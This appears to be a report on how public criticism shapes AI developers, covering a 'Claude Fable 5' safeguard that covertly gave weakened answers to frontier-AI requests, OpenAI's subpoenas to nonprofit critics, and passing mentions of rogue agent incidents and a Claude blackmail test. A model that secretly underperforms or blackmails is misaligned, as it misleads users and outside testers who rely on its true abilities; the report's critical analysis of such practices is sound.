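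Disclosure might also attract investigators. In October 2026, Duball reported in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that California's attorney general had served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena while the company was revealing more rogue agent activity. But the attorney general had opened the investigation after the Hugging Face attack, so OpenAI would probably have faced questions even if it had published nothing about its other incidents. OpenAI also kept publishing, releasing four more reports two weeks later.

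### Claude Fable 5

A year after the blackmail story, Anthropic faced a backlash over a safeguard. On 9 June 2026 it released Claude Fable 5, a public version of a model it otherwise offered only to vetted partners. Anthropic disclosed on page 13 of the system card that Fable 5 would give deliberately weakened answers to requests that seemed aimed at developing frontier language models, and that users would not be able to tell.

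The software developer Willison (2026) copied out the original passage on 10 June. Anthropic planned to weaken the answers by altering the user's prompt, steering the model's internal activity or using a lightly retrained version of the model. It estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. It said it worried that Fable 5 would speed up other developers, who might build equally dangerous systems without comparable safeguards. Anthropic admitted it was unsure how serious this risk was.

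Researchers objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on models that anyone can download and modify, argued in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that a model that becomes less intelligent without telling its user is "categorically misaligned". According to Goldman's (2026) *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage". Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reported that critics also worried academics could no longer measure the model properly. That would itself be a safety problem, because outside testers who unknowingly received weakened answers could underestimate the model's abilities.

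On 10 June Anthropic apologised, said it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and promised to make the limits visible. It revised the system card the next day and listed the change in a changelog at the front.

| | On release, 9 June | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Requests affected | Frontier model development, such as building systems for large-scale training or designing AI chips | The same |
| What the user gets | A weakened answer from Fable 5 | An answer from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, or a refusal for some developers' software |
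| What the user is told | Nothing | That the safeguard was triggered, every time |
| Innocent requests caught | Very few, according to Anthropic | Possibly more while Anthropic refines the filter |

Anthropic ended the secrecy but kept the limits, although several critics had objected to the limits too. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, argued that Anthropic was using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging anyone else who tried, which would increase the imbalance of power. Willison welcomed the end of the secrecy but thought dropping the limits entirely would be much better.

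Anthropic's explanation, which Willison reproduced, suggests how the criticism could have made the safeguard worse. People can reword a request until it gets past a visible safeguard, so Anthropic has to make it more robust. If the safeguard is hidden, it can target requests more narrowly and catch fewer innocent ones. Fable 5's other new safeguards, for subjects such as biology and hacking, were visible from the start, and Anthropic said that fewer than 5% of sessions triggered them. That figure is only a rough guide to how often the visible limits on AI development would misfire, because they cover a different subject.

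But users can spot a visible safeguard's mistakes. A reporter for Understanding AI asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" on 10 June and saw the model downgrade the request. The next day, the same question got a normal answer. If the biology filter had been hidden, the reporter might have received a poor answer and blamed the model.

There is also some doubt that the limits were mainly a safety measure. Lambert thought they had more to do with protecting Anthropic's competitive position, and one heading in the revised system card calls them "competitive use safeguards". The company could have had both motives. Many of the critics had their own interests too, because they built AI models and stood to lose the use of the best one available.

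The evidence that criticism caused the change is unusually strong, because Anthropic reversed its decision in about a day and apologised for what researchers had complained about. The effect on safety is much less clear. The change probably made the limits easier to evade, but it also let testers know when they were no longer measuring Fable 5. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether the hidden version had slowed any competitor. It had little time to, and a separate export-control order soon took the model offline until 1 July, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

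Lambert had objected to the secrecy and asked why Anthropic didn't use a visible classifier for AI research, as it did for its other safety concerns, and the company adopted one. His criticism gave Anthropic a way to fix the fault and keep the safeguard.

Cynical executives at other companies could conclude that Anthropic's mistake was disclosing its hidden limits. The critics learned about the limits only because Anthropic had described them, and a safeguard that affects 0.03% of traffic might otherwise have gone unnoticed for a long time. However, customers sometimes notice undisclosed changes. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had quietly changed its coding tool, Claude Code, and many developers complained that it had got worse.

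### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

On 19 August 2025 a man arrived at Tyler Johnston's home in Oklahoma with subpoenas from OpenAI, which are legal orders to produce documents or testimony. They were addressed to Johnston and to the Midas Project, the organisation he founded and where he was the only employee. The Midas Project had helped to publish a 50-page report on OpenAI's shift from nonprofit to profit-making company, and had organised an open letter about the change that gathered more than 10,000 signatures. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) reported that at least seven nonprofits, including the Future of Life Institute, said they had received subpoenas from OpenAI.

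OpenAI issued the subpoenas as part of its defence against Elon Musk, who had sued to stop the restructuring. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, called the subpoenas a routine step in litigation and said the company wanted to know who was funding these groups and whether they were coordinating with Musk. One of the groups, the AI policy group Encode, had filed a brief supporting Musk's case.

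The requests went well beyond Musk, however. thezvi, in *OpenAI #15*, reprinted all nine that OpenAI had sent to Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel. Five concerned links with Musk or with other named parties, such as Meta, and one concerned bids to buy OpenAI. The other three asked for:

- every source of Encode's funding, with dates and amounts
- all documents about OpenAI's governance or structure
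- all documents about SB 53, which Encode had worked on and the legislature was still debating.

Kwon replied that asking for "all" documents is standard language, which the two sides' lawyers then narrow. He also said that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53, but Zeff (2025) reported in *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* that OpenAI's policy staff had lobbied against the bill.

Michael Page, a former litigator who had worked at OpenAI, pointed out that the Midas Project and two of the other groups had filed nothing in Musk's case. But all the groups had criticised the restructuring. Page had worked with several of them, but James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, also found it "really hard" to see how the requests were relevant to the lawsuit. The journalist Timothy Lee suggested a less sinister explanation, that OpenAI had hired aggressive lawyers and not supervised them closely.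 That became harder to believe once Kwon defended the requests instead of withdrawing them.

Whatever OpenAI's motive, the subpoenas harmed its critics. Encode, which had three full-time staff, avoided a large legal bill only because lawyers worked for it for free. Johnston tried to buy legal insurance afterwards, but every insurer refused, at least one explicitly because of the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. The subpoenas also threatened people who had spoken in confidence. The Midas Project had talked to former OpenAI employees for its report, and according to Futurism, Johnston told an interviewer that OpenAI wanted to know about every one of them and what the Midas Project had said to them.

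Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, publicly objected to the subpoenas. He wrote that "this doesn't seem great", and that saying so was possibly a risk to his "whole career". He contrasted the subpoenas with the exit agreements of 2024, when OpenAI had reassured him by admitting its mistake and correcting it. He warned that the company could lose people's trust if it even seemed to be targeting "the little guy".

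The matter ended without a clear ruling on whether OpenAI had gone too far. In August, a magistrate judge said the court was reconsidering how much discovery to allow after seeing how much OpenAI was seeking. On 29 August, the judge blocked further inquiries into Musk's takeover bid and Meta's part in it for the time being (Koenig, 2025, *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*). Calvin refused to hand over private messages and says OpenAI never answered his objection. In October, Kwon said this stage of the case had closed with most of OpenAI's questions unanswered. OpenAI completed its restructuring that month, and a federal judge rejected Musk's suit in May 2026 (Konduparty, 2026).

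The subpoenas did not silence the best-known recipients. SB 53 became law, the Future of Life Institute kept grading OpenAI, and Johnston was still criticising the company in September 2026. But other groups may have been more easily frightened. Many of the nonprofit leaders Zeff contacted would speak only anonymously because they feared retaliation, and The Chronicle of Philanthropy found in 2026 that the subpoenas were among the reasons OpenAI still unsettled nonprofit leaders. Even critics who keep talking can lose time and attention. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation, another recipient, complained that attention had shifted from the restructuring to the subpoenas.

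Public criticism of an AI developer can bring expensive legal demands. Nobody knows how much criticism those demands have prevented, because nobody can count the reports that small groups decided not to write. The critics who received the demands were also campaigning about OpenAI's structure and a proposed law, so someone who reports a dangerous chatbot may not be treated the same way.

Clear cases of retaliation from 2026 are harder to find. OpenAI's firing of three safety researchers that autumn may be one, but the company denies firing them for raising concerns. Anthropic, by contrast, gave METR more access after METR published a critical review.

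### Would the same rules for every developer help?

Silence has drawbacks too, as OpenAI's handling of the German wiki showed. Private criticism doesn't punish developers for being open, but it leaves the public uninformed about safety failures.

Companies are penalized for openness largely because their competitors disclose less. In May 2025, readers saw a blackmail result for Anthropic's Claude but no comparable figure for competitors' models, so they couldn't tell whether Claude was unusually dangerous or Anthropic had just tested more thoroughly. If every developer had to run the same test and publish the result, the developer whose model did worst would get the worst headlines. Critics can partly achieve this without a law by testing several companies' products at once, as Gender Shades did, or by asking less open companies for the same test results that the most open one has already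 published.

SB 53 is only a partial fix, because a company can still avoid an embarrassing result by not running the test that would produce it. Anthropic's reason for limiting Fable 5 was that competitors might build equally dangerous models with less protection. That reason would be weaker under a law that also set minimum safeguards for every frontier developer.

Disclosure laws would do little about subpoenas, which are an ordinary part of litigation. Grimmelmann suggested that OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay the nonprofits' legal fees. Courts could require something similar when a company makes sweeping demands of a small organisation that isn't a party to the case, so that a critic with three employees doesn't have to depend on free legal help.
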